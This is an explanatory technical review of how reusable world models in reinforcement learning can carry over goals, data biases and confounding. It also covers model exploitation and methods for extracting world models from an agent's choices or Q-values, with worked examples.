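In *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of such a model are worth transferring. Their method, XTRA, uses EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that has extra losses and needs less experience. They trained one model on recordings of several Atari games, then trained it further on a new game for 100,000 steps while continuing to train it on the old ones. Across five shooting games and five maze games, XTRA's average score was 23% higher than that of EfficientZero trained from scratch.

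On the shooting games, they then transferred only some parts of the model and gave the rest random weights. Transferring the encoder alone helped slightly, while transferring the encoder and dynamics together produced most of the gain. Adding the heads that predict value and policy made no significant difference to how fast the agent learned, but it mattered when the agent had to play the new game without further training.

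This is good news for anyone who wants to discard the parts most likely to hold a goal. But MuZero's dynamics function also predicts reward, so when Xu and colleagues tested the dynamics, they transferred the old reward predictor too.

Two other results point to missing information. Pretraining on maze games gave almost no advantage in shooting games. When Xu and colleagues froze the pretrained encoder, the agent learned faster at first but eventually fell behind, which they attribute to the change in the game's appearance. Because the games differ in appearance, rules and reward, neither result shows how much the old rewards were responsible.

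The old policy can sometimes be useful too. *Investigating the Role of Model-Based Learning in Exploration and Transfer* found that both the policy and the dynamics model contributed to success on new reward functions. But the agents in that study had learned through curiosity-driven exploration, so their policies were not tied to an earlier task.

#### Restarting everything except the model

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) kept reward out of the world model's training. Their system, MPAIL2, infers a reward by comparing a robot's behaviour with recorded demonstrations, but it trains its encoder and dynamics only to predict the next latent states.

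A real robot arm first learned to push a block in one direction, then received demonstrations of pushing it in the opposite direction. When all the weights were transferred, the best saved version succeeded in 90% of trials after 60 episodes, or about 20 minutes. Training from scratch took 140 episodes to reach 88%. In a similar test of picking up and placing a block, the best versions reached 94% with transfer and 53% without.

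The more informative test transferred only the encoder and dynamics, and gave the reward, value and policy networks random weights. The robot learned about as well as it had with everything transferred. For these tasks, then, the benefit of the old training came from the encoder and dynamics, which had never received a reward signal.

Han and colleagues also tested a version without a planner, which acted directly on its policy network. With all the old weights, its best success rate at pushing in the new direction was 14%, compared with 53% when trained from scratch. The old weights had helped the robot that planned. These results fit the idea that the policy retains the first task, although networks can also become harder to retrain for reasons unrelated to goals. Han and colleagues think planning helps because the planner can ignore the actions proposed by the policy when they conflict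 with the new reward.

The evidence comes from three training runs per task, and the old and new tasks were very similar. Han and colleagues also picked the best saved versions afterwards. The transferred robot got a faster start, but at the end of training it pushed the block successfully in 64% of trials, compared with 80% for the robot trained from scratch.

A simulation experiment reversed MPAIL2's usual design by letting the reward and value losses train the encoder as well, as in TD-MPC2. In four of five runs, the latent states for the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of the training. The total number of successes fell from 244 to 100 on average. The objective caused a severe loss of information, but the result doesn't show that TD-MPC2 would collapse in the same way, because TD-MPC2 normally trains on a fixed reward, while MPAIL2's reward keeps changing as the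 robot learns.

#### Taking the goal from somewhere else

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a system in which the world model never receives the goal. The model predicts video from pictures of the robot's planned poses. A separate vision-language model takes the task as text, proposes movements, and uses the predicted video to correct or rank them.

For one test, Zhang and colleagues trained the world model on single household tasks, then had the system perform pairs of those tasks in sequence. It succeeded in 72% of trials, compared with 42% for the same vision-language model and policy without imagined video. When they moved the objects to new positions, the success rates were 82% and 38%. On two new simulated tasks, after extra training on 50 exploratory attempts, the rates were 78% and 40%.

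They also had a real robot put a can in a basket. The world model's extra training consisted of ten failed attempts with a green can. The system then succeeded in 65% of 40 trials with a green or a purple can, compared with 10% without imagined video. A model can evidently learn something useful for a goal from failed attempts at it.

Zhang and colleagues support the design with a theorem about tasks that share dynamics but differ in rewards. With K training episodes, a planner that learns the dynamics falls short of the best possible total reward by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√K, regardless of the number of tasks. For any learner that imitates experts, there are cases where the average shortfall is at least proportional to the smaller of H and H|S||C|/K, where H is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states and |C| the number of tasks. This is because every observed transition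 provides information about the dynamics of all the tasks, while an expert's action is informative only about that expert's task.

The theorem requires a way to evaluate rewards on new tasks, which the vision-language model provides here. It also assumes that the planner learns the dynamics over the full set of states. A model that represents the occupied corridor and the empty one as the same state doesn't meet that condition, and the vision-language model's reward evaluation can't account for a person who never appears in the video.

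### Same environment, new reward

Most of these experiments changed more than the reward, but Tamassia and colleagues came closer to isolating it. They trained DreamerV3 in five environments, each with one fixed goal. Four were versions of a building with four rooms, where the agent had to reach the middle of the top-right room. The fifth was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. They then moved the goal to the opposite room, or the boxes' targets to the opposite side, and left the dynamics unchanged.

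Researchers froze the world model, relabelled the old recordings with the new rewards, and trained a new reward head, episode-end predictor, actor and critic. They trained the policy entirely on experience simulated by the world model. The new agent failed in all five environments. When the researchers also trained the world model, the agent succeeded in one environment, the smallest of the four-room grids.

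The paper's own design passes all reward information through a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates. When those coordinates were supplied during training, new agents adapted to all five new goals. The comparison with DreamerV3 isn't quite fair, because DreamerV3 never received the coordinates. But a version of the design that had to learn the properties itself still adapted in four of the five environments.

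DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in the larger grid or Sokoban, so its failures there may come from a poor model rather than from its reward. A poor model can't be the whole explanation, though, because the version without supplied coordinates also had trouble learning those two tasks and must have adapted in at least one of them.

It is also unclear what DreamerV3's frozen model lacked. In the grid environments its picture loss should have preserved the agent's position, because the picture shows the whole grid. The new reward head may have failed to learn from rare rewards, or the imagined rollouts may have been poor near the new goal. The learning curves show only the agents' reward, which would be zero both for an agent that kept returning to the top-right room and for one that wandered. The first behavior would suggest an inherited goal, and the second would suggest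 missing information.

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by training world models under different rewards and then comparing new agents that use them for the same new task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the related point that knowledge acquired without reward may have no visible effect until a reward makes it relevant, as in the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments on latent learning. To show that such knowledge transfers, researchers need to compare the agent with a matched one that lacked the earlier experience.

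In the warehouse, the experiment could use one set of recordings and three identical networks. One would be trained with rewards for deliveries, one with those rewards plus penalties for driving past people, and one with no reward. Researchers would then freeze all three, add new heads, and give each new agent the task of reaching the charger while avoiding people. Because the recordings are the same, any consistent difference would come from the objective. If the agent with the delivery-trained model hit more people than the others, reward training would probably have removed information about people. If it also drifted towards the packing station, despite having entirely new heads, that would be evidence of a goal in the encoder or dynamics. None of the experiments so far has found such a goal.

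## Does the data the first agent gathered bias the model?

A world model's training data usually comes from the first agent's behaviour, which can bias the model even if the model never received a reward. The first agent may not have gone where the new agent needs to go. Its choices may also have depended on information missing from the model's inputs. The second problem is more dangerous because collecting more of the same data doesn't fix it and the model's predictions look no less certain.

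### Where the first agent went

Suppose the parcel robot spent 99% of its time near the packing station, where its model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, and 1% near the charger, where the model puts 30% on the wrong ones. The model's average error over that robot's logs is about 1.3%. The charging robot spends 80% of its time near the charger, so the same model's average error for it is about 24%. An engineer who tested the model on the first robot's recordings would see only the 1.3% error.

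Theoretical guarantees have the same limit. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) shows that a planner with a good model of the data will do nearly as well as any policy whose states and actions are distributed much like the data. It gives no such guarantee for policies whose states or actions are rare in the data. Human demonstrations are therefore good training data if the agent will do the demonstrator's job, but may be poor data otherwise.

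### How one-step errors grow

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the true value, V̂ is the value in the model, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. ε_R is the model's largest error in the expected reward for one step. ε_T is its largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. Moving 1% of the probability from the correct next state to a wrong one gives ε_T = 0.02, because the sum counts both the loss and the gain. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter.

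The effect of a reward error grows in proportion to the horizon, but the effect of a transition error grows with the square of the horizon, because one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. With perfect rewards and a 1% transition error, the error bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which is too loose to be much use to an engineer.

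Lobel and Parr prove a tighter bound by tracking how much the predicted and true distributions overlap. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. With a 1% error, this lower limit is 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred, and the bounds on the value error are 0.83 out of 10 and 50 out of 100. The policy a planner picks can fall short of the best policy by up to twice these bounds, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one picked.

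The lemma assumes that the error stays below ε_T in every state, but the first agent's logs can't establish this for states it never visited. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version with separate terms for the model's error and for the difference between the new policy and the behaviour policy. It also says that some methods keep imagined rollouts under about ten steps because of compounding error. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes less of the problem to compounding. In its version, the error grows only linearly with the horizon if the one-step error is small in the states that the new policy visits, and it suggests that this condition usually fails. When a model is reused, meeting that condition depends on how well the first agent's data cover those states.

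### The driver who never speeds on ice

A set of driving logs can show how confounding differs from poor coverage. Roads are icy on 20% of days. The first driver speeds on dry roads but never on ice. Speeding causes a crash 1% of the time on dry roads and 50% of the time on ice. The world model's inputs include the car's speed but nothing that indicates ice. Every speeding trip in the logs took place on a dry road, so the model learns that speeding leads to a crash 1% of the time. For a new agent that always speeds, the true risk is

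0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

The model's estimate matches the logs, in which the crash risk was 1% when this driver was speeding. But a planner needs the risk of speeding whatever the weather. Statisticians write the first risk as P(crash | speed) and the second as P(crash | do(speed)), where "do" means that someone sets the action from outside. Ice is a confounder because it affected both whether the driver sped and whether the car crashed.

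Changing the first driver's habits separates the two problems. In the first two rows below, the driver speeds on every dry day.

| First driver on icy days | Crash risk of speeding, learned without an ice input | Crash risk of speeding on ice, learned with an ice input |
|---|---|---|
| Never speeds | 1% | A guess, since there are no examples |
| Speeds on one day in ten | 2.2% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin every day, icy or dry | 10.8% | 50% |

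If the model has an ice input, the only problem with the first driver's logs is missing coverage, which an engineer can find by counting examples. The second driver's logs fill that gap, but a model without an ice input still underestimates the risk almost fivefold. Counting examples wouldn't reveal this error, because the logs include plenty of speeding, and ten times as many logs would only make the 2.2% estimate more precise. The model would also pass a test on new trips by the same driver, whose caution is part of the model's estimate of how dangerous speeding is.

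*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that any information the behaviour policy used and the model lacks is a confounder. Models that skip intermediate observations can have this problem even if the agent's sensors recorded everything. The paper counts MuZero as one of these models because it predicts ahead from a starting state and a list of actions.

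In one example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1 and hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, so always hugging earns 0.25 on average. The agent that gathered the data mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, so a model that doesn't represent which bear the agent met predicts a reward close to 1 for "visit, then hug". A planner using this model would therefore choose the forest, where it can earn at most 0.5 on average, over staying at home, which earns 0.6.

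Rezende and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on a record, z, of something that lies between the agent's internal state and its action. For the driver, z could be a note of whether he judged the road dangerous. The model then averages over all the notes, not just those that accompanied the action:

P(crash | do(speed)) = Σ_z P(z) P(crash | speed, z)

This gives the correct 10.8% for the driver who speeds on one icy day in ten, but it fails for the driver who never speeds on icy days, because the logs have no speeding trips with the note "dangerous". Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can't add such notes afterwards.

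Reuse makes confounding more likely whenever the first agent had better sensors than the later learner. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes this case, in which the recorded decisions reflect information that the later learner never receives. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, call ordinary model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" in such settings. They correct the reward estimates with proxy variables, which are observable stand-ins for the hidden context, as air temperature might be for ice.

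Another approach is to assume the worst that the data allow. The first driver sped on 80% of days and crashed on 1% of those. The logs don't show what would have happened if the driver had sped on the other 20%, so the risk of always speeding could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. A planner that assumes 20.8% is too cautious, but it won't underestimate the danger of speeding on ice. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) trains policies on this principle. On twelve Atari games with hidden confounders, its method consistently beat a standard algorithm that ignored them.

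### Taking one's own action as evidence

A related error occurs in sequence models, which learn to predict a whole interaction step by step, including the actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games, without being shown beforehand where the prize is, learns to predict that each box will be opened half the time and that the opened box will contain the prize.

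When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then treats this choice as if the expert had made it. The expert would open box 1 only if the prize were there, so when the model picks box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

With θ for the arrangement of the boxes, a for the action and o for what the box turned out to hold, the mistaken update is

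P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the evidence that an expert's choice provides. A random choice provides none, so the correct update leaves that factor out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The model should learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

Ortega and colleagues distinguish this "self-delusion" from confounding in the data. Even a model with the exact probabilities for the boxes, the expert and the prize makes the mistake if it conditions on its own action. A sequence model of the cautious driver would infer from its own decision to speed that the road was dry. The mistake disappears when the observations reveal what the expert knew, for example if the ice is visible. Otherwise, correcting it requires knowing what caused what in the original data.

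### Video models that expect success

Most robot demonstrations show someone succeeding, so a video model trained on them might learn that a gripper reaching for a cup ends up holding it, whatever the command was. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that if every situation in the data appears with only one action, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the recorded outcomes as well as one that uses it. The proof doesn't show that real networks ignore the action, so they also tested some.

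Researchers altered successful action sequences, ran them in a robot simulator and recorded which ones failed. Cosmos Policy, a released model that predicts future images and a score for success, gave 79% of 484 failures a score above 0.5. Its average score was 0.603 for successful sequences and 0.601 for failed ones. On a different set of tasks, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated nearly all the successes as failures. The underlying fault seems to be that the score hardly depends on the action, and optimism is only one result.

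Fine-tuning on the altered sequences, both failed and successful, reduced the share of failures rated as successes to between 30% and 43% across four trained models. In a matched comparison, the robot's own fresh failures helped much less. The average gap between successes and failures was 0.014 with them and 0.124 with altered sequences. One likely reason is that an altered sequence shows a second action in a situation the model was already trained on. However, fine-tuning on altered sequences also raised false alarms on successful sequences from 31% to 38%, and it didn't make the robot more successful.

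*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations with commands that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early, and scored how often the predicted video showed the failure. The smaller version of the DreamDojo model scored 48.7 out of 100. After further training on mostly successful demonstrations by one type of robot, its task completion score under normal commands rose from 14 to 92, but its score for showing failures fell to 23.1. The larger version scored 12.8 for showing failures both before and after this training. Vision-language models judged the videos and agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time.

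Training that makes a model look better at a task can also make it worse at predicting failures.

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared generated videos with what the same actions did in a simulator. Their error score measures how far the robot arm's path in the video is from its path in the simulator, and adds a penalty if the picture breaks down. For all six models trained on expert demonstrations, the error was 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres larger on actions that differed from the expert's. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the overall error of one model, Motus, from 7.1 to 3.7 centimetres.

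Optimism also distorts comparisons between policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) fits a line to a baseline world model's estimates of how often various robot policies succeed. On that line, a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time gets an estimate of about 18%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 91%. The model overestimates weak policies most, and a new agent's policy is weak when it starts to learn. Further training on altered actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

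*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a model trained on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks. It concludes that hallucination, meaning fluent video that departs from the real dynamics, is inherently a problem of data coverage. Hansen and Wang could predict where hallucination would happen, and they adapted the model to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 real trajectories. Their conclusion fits most of the evidence on video models, but it would not apply to the driving model, whose logs contain many examples of speeding.

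### Model exploitation

Random errors are enough to cause model exploitation. If a planner compares 100 plans whose true value is 0, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the top plan will score about 2.5 entirely because of error. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* that scoring more candidates makes such overoptimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the data.

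*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. Suppose the time saved by speeding is worth 1, a crash is worth −20, and driving slowly is worth 0. The confounded driving model puts the chance of a crash when speeding at 0.01, which gives speeding a value of 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.8. The true chance is 0.108, so the true value is 1 − 0.108 × 20 = −1.16. The model therefore ranks speeding above driving slowly, although driving slowly is better.

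The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions. Unless the model and the environment rank all policies in the same order, some small change to a policy will raise its value in the model and lower it in the environment. The theorem excludes cases where the model or the environment gives all policies the same value. Reversals remain almost unavoidable even if the agent chooses only among nearly optimal policies.

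The theorem says that a reversal exists, not that it is large or that a planner will find it. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before the model and the environment can disagree about a pair by more than some amount ε, each in its own favour. If δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, the safe effective horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

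With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of ε = 1 and an error of δ = 1%, the horizon H is 11 steps. Extending H to 101 steps, about nine times as long, requires an error of 0.01%, which is 100 times smaller. These results assume a finite number of states and actions. An engineer who has only the first agent's data can't measure δ, because it depends on the model's worst prediction across all states and actions.

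### When avoiding uncertainty leads to more collisions

Many methods keep the planner away from predictions that look uncertain, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) summarises several of these methods. MOPO trains several copies of the model and subtracts a penalty from the reward where they disagree. MOReL ends an imagined rollout when the uncertainty gets too high. COMBO lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data.

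Some planners instead stay close to the behaviour policy. The main planner that Kim and colleagues use chooses each action with a probability proportional to

π_b(a) × exp(û(a)/β)

Here π_b(a) is the estimated probability that the first agent would have taken the action, û(a) is the predicted usefulness and β sets how strong the restraint is. The restraint limits exploitation, but by design it also carries the first agent's behavior over to the new agent. If the first agent never took an action, π_b(a) is zero and the new agent won't take it either.

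In *Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang (2026) tested whether an uncertainty penalty makes a robot safer. The simulated robot crossed a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a laser sensor (lidar) to measure distances. Its world model had learned from 200 recorded episodes. At each step, the planner compared 50 ten-step action sequences. It scored each one by the robot's final distance from the goal plus λ times a measure of risk. Wang kept the model and planner fixed and changed only the risk measure and its weight, λ.

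| Measure of risk | Collisions, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between copies of the model | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past crashes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Wang's explanation is that the copies disagree where the future is hard to predict, while collisions happen near obstacles. The correlation between the two was only about 0.11. The penalty pushed the robot towards predictable places, which in narrow corridors could be close to an obstacle.

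Each figure comes from 200 episodes, so the rise from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions. That is modest evidence that the penalty does harm, but good evidence that it didn't help where other measures did. The distance measure's success is not very surprising, because a collision is a distance of zero. The learned predictor is the more useful result for tasks with no such obvious measure. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot can't observe everything and failures are abrupt, and says that uncertainty penalties work better in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't help with the driving model either, because separately trained copies would all give 1%.

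### Repairing the predictions

RENEW tries to correct the model instead of avoiding its weak spots. Someone looks at two predicted transitions and says which is more physically realistic. It is important not to ask which is better at the task, because a person might prefer the robot that reaches its goal by passing through a wall. Training then adjusts the model so that it gives the realistic transition a higher probability. If ℓ is the log-probability that the model assigns to a predicted sequence σ, the chance that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is modelled as

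P(σ₀ preferred to σ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)))

RENEW collects preference labels mainly from states where copies of the model make different predictions. It doesn't train on the original data, so it suits an engineer who has only a checkpoint. Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained models of small mazes on 500 transitions per copy, then used 1,600 preference labels to repair them. In 10-by-10 mazes, the share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the labels came from randomly chosen states. In 20-by-20 mazes, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9%. RENEW also improved the model in Sokoban, where labels from random states made it worse.

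A computer program that knew the true transitions provided all the preference labels, so the results don't show how well the method works with people, who make mistakes. Preferences also carry little information, so learning a model from scratch took about a million labels to match or beat 1,000 ordinary transitions. The repair experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty, but not whether a planner still found errors to exploit. The method also probably wouldn't fix the driving model, because a video of a car speeding safely looks realistic and the error is in how often the model predicts one.

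Kim and colleagues' system, CURE, checks whether the first agent's data can support the planner's choices before choosing a repair. It divides the probability that the planner takes an action by the probability that the first agent did. An action that the first agent took 1% of the time and the planner always takes gets a weight of 100, so even a small model error there counts heavily. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, the decisions that passed the check fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, and the others by 0.38. How convincing the videos looked did not show which decisions were good.

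CURE can give more weight in training to examples of actions that are rare in the data, but if the first agent never took an action, someone has to carry it out and record the result. With 10,000 clips, ten possible actions and a cap of 20 on the weights, the number of clips required for a missing action is about 50 under CURE's formula.

CURE assumes that no hidden factor affected both the actions and their outcomes. The driving model could pass CURE's check, because speeding is common in the logs. To correct that model, someone would have to record trips in which the choice to speed did not depend on the ice, preferably on a test track.

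## Can knowledge of the world be extracted from an agent without its goals?

An engineer can copy a world model only if it exists as a separate part. DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and MuZero all have networks that predict what follows an action, but a model-free agent learns only a policy or a value function and never predicts the next state. If the warehouse operator wanted to discard such an agent and keep its knowledge, as Ruthenis proposed, someone would first have to infer that knowledge from the agent's choices or value estimates, which also depend on its goals.

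A single choice is weak evidence of what an agent knows, because the choice also depends on the agent's goals. A robot that turns left may want something on the left or believe that the right is blocked. Knowledge is easier to separate from goals if the agent can pursue many different goals and someone else picks them. The goals are then known, so whatever else shapes the agent's choices should come from its knowledge of what its actions do.

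### Offering the agent a bet

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must encode an accurate world model, even if no one designed it to have one.

The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and always does the same thing in the same circumstances. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 50% of the time.

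Suppose someone wants to know how often the command "forward" moves the robot out of a certain cell. They offer the robot a choice of two goals. One is to turn left now, then try the command 50 times from that cell and succeed at most k times. The other is to turn right now, then make the same 50 attempts and succeed more than k times. The robot's first turn shows which goal it chose, so it doesn't have to make the 50 attempts.

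"More than k" is usually the better bet when k is 0 and is impossible when k is 50. As k rises, a perfect agent switches from one goal to the other at the median number of successes, so dividing the switching point by 50 estimates the probability. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete world model, P̂.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. It can't be far off, because it would then be choosing a goal with a much lower chance of success than the alternative. Richens and colleagues turn this into a limit on the error:

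|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.2, the error limit is √(0.5/79.2), or about 0.08, so the estimate lies between 0.42 and 0.58. The formula contains a 2 because each attempt uses two sub-goals. The first is to get to the cell and give the command, and the second is to land in the right place. Fifty attempts therefore need a depth of about 100.

The actual error can be much smaller. With P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the chance of more than 24 successes is 0.556 and the chance of at most 24 is 0.444. An agent that bet on "at most 24" would have slightly less than 80% of the best possible chance, and δ = 0.2 requires at least 80%. The agent therefore has to switch its bet between 24 and 25, which puts the estimate within 0.01 of P.

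The error limit shrinks as goals get deeper, even for an agent that often fails. An agent with δ = 0.9 may fail 90% of the time at goals that a perfect agent always achieves. Its error limit is 0.22 at depth 100 but 0.02 at depth 10,000. So an agent that has even a modest chance of succeeding at very long tasks must know its environment well.

Rare events are harder to recover. If "forward" causes a crash 1% of the time, the limit at n = 100 and δ = 0.2 is 0.016, which is larger than the crash probability. Even a perfect agent would bet on no crashes in 50 attempts, because the chance of none is 0.99^50, or 61%. Its choices would be the same if crashes never happened. This is a serious problem for anyone using the extracted model to check for danger.

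#### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be extracted from an agent that cares only about the very next state. Such an agent needs to know which action gives it the best chance, but not how good that chance is. If all the robot's commands have the same effect, for example, any command is optimal whether it reaches the next cell 1% or 99% of the time, so the robot's choices don't narrow down that probability. Longer goals are more informative because they make the agent compare different numbers of successes and failures.

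#### Agents that choose at random

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see the whole state and agents that randomise. For randomising agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the probability in question.

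The guarantee is also weaker. With 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, Cifuentes's formula limits the error to about 0.13 instead of 0.08. Another version of the proof needs far fewer goals, which helps because "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" covers more than 600 trillion orders of success and failure when written out as lists of sub-goals.

### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues used a simpler procedure in their experiments. They first had the agent choose whether to bet on a success or a failure in a single attempt. If the agent preferred success, they offered it a choice between n successes in a row and k failures in a row, and raised k until it preferred the successes.

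On the warehouse's slippery floor, where "forward" works 90% of the time, the probability of 50 successes in a row is about 0.005. The probability of two failures in a row is 0.01, and of three, 0.001. A robot that knows the floor would bet on two failures rather than 50 successes, but on 50 successes rather than three failures. The procedure assumes the bet switches at the midpoint, 2.5 failures, and solves P^50 = (1 − P)^2.5. This gives P = 0.894, close to the true value of 0.9.

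Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the extraction still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in a transition probability was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200 or more.

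However, each of these agents had learned a world model from its random steps and chose its actions by planning with that model. The extraction procedure used only the choices, so the experiment is good evidence that choices can reveal a model the agent already uses. According to the theorem, a sufficiently capable model-free agent would give the same kind of answers, but the experiment didn't test one.

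The procedure also needs a list of all the states and an agent that can act on goals such as "50 successes in a row". A robot that works from camera images and has learned only to carry parcels meets neither requirement.

### Working backwards from values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use an agent's values instead of its choices. Many model-free agents learn a function Q(s,a,g), which estimates the total discounted reward for goal g after taking action a in state s. Letcher and colleagues rely on the fact that this value should equal the average worth of the possible next states:

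Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s'|s,a) M(s',g)

M(s',g), the worth of landing in state s', is the reward for getting there plus γ times the agent's own estimate of what it will earn afterwards. Someone who has the agent's Q-values, its policy, the discount factor γ and the reward for each goal can calculate every M. Only P is missing. Ordinary Q-learning uses experience of the environment to find Q, and their method, P-learning, uses Q to find P:

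1. Start with a guess, P₀, of the probabilities of the next states.
2. Use the guess to calculate what the Q-value should be for some state, action and goal.
3. Subtract the agent's actual Q-value.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference, and repeat for other states, actions and goals.

P-learning needs no new data from the environment. In a small environment, the probabilities for one state and action form a list P, the Q-values for all the goals form a list Q, and the worths form a table M with a row for each goal and a column for each next state. Each round of P-learning then changes P to

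P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

where α sets the size of the step. If α is small enough, the process ends at

M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, the closest thing to an inverse for a table that may not have one, and I is the identity matrix. M⁺Q is the part that the agent's values determine. The second term is the part of the original guess at the probabilities that has no effect on any goal's Q-values, so P-learning never corrects it. If the agent has enough sufficiently different goals, M⁺M equals I and the second term is zero.

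#### Three cells in a row

Suppose an action takes the robot to the west, middle or east cell in a row of three. The packing station is in the middle cell. Arriving there earns a reward of 1, and each extra step needed to get there multiplies that reward by 0.9. Under this goal, landing in the middle is worth 1 and landing on either side is worth 0.9.

If the agent's Q-value for the action is 0.9, the action can't lead to the middle, because any chance of that would raise the average above 0.9. But the action could always lead west, always lead east, or lead each way half the time, and its Q-value would still be 0.9. This is the problem of value equivalence again, since models that predict different next states give the same values.

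With a starting guess of 0.6 for west and 0.2 for each of the others, the term M⁺Q gives west and east the same value, about 0.31. The 0.4 difference between them in the final answer comes entirely from the second term. A reader of the extracted model might conclude that the agent expects to go west, when that was only the extractor's guess.

The basic formula can also give probabilities that don't add up to 1. Letcher and colleagues describe a version that moves the guess back to valid probabilities after each step. In this example, it ends with 0.7 for west, 0.3 for east and 0 for the middle, so it excludes the middle but still leaves the guess in place.

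With a second goal, we can tell where the action leads. If the charger is in the east cell, landing there is worth 1, landing in the middle 0.9 and landing in the west 0.81. A Q-value of 1 for charging means the action always leads east, 0.81 means it always leads west, and 0.905 means an even chance of each.

In this example, an error in the Q-values affects the model more when east and west have similar values. Their values differ by 0.19 under the charging goal, so an error of 0.01 in the Q-value for that goal shifts the estimated split by about five percentage points. If they differed by only 0.01, the same error could change the estimate from "always west" to "always east".

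#### How many goals are enough?

If the outcome of every action is certain, one goal is enough to extract the agent's knowledge of the world, as long as no two states have the same value. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost every possible reward function meets this condition. Simple goals such as "reach the station" often don't, because many states may be equally far from the station, but adding a little random noise to the rewards removes the ties.

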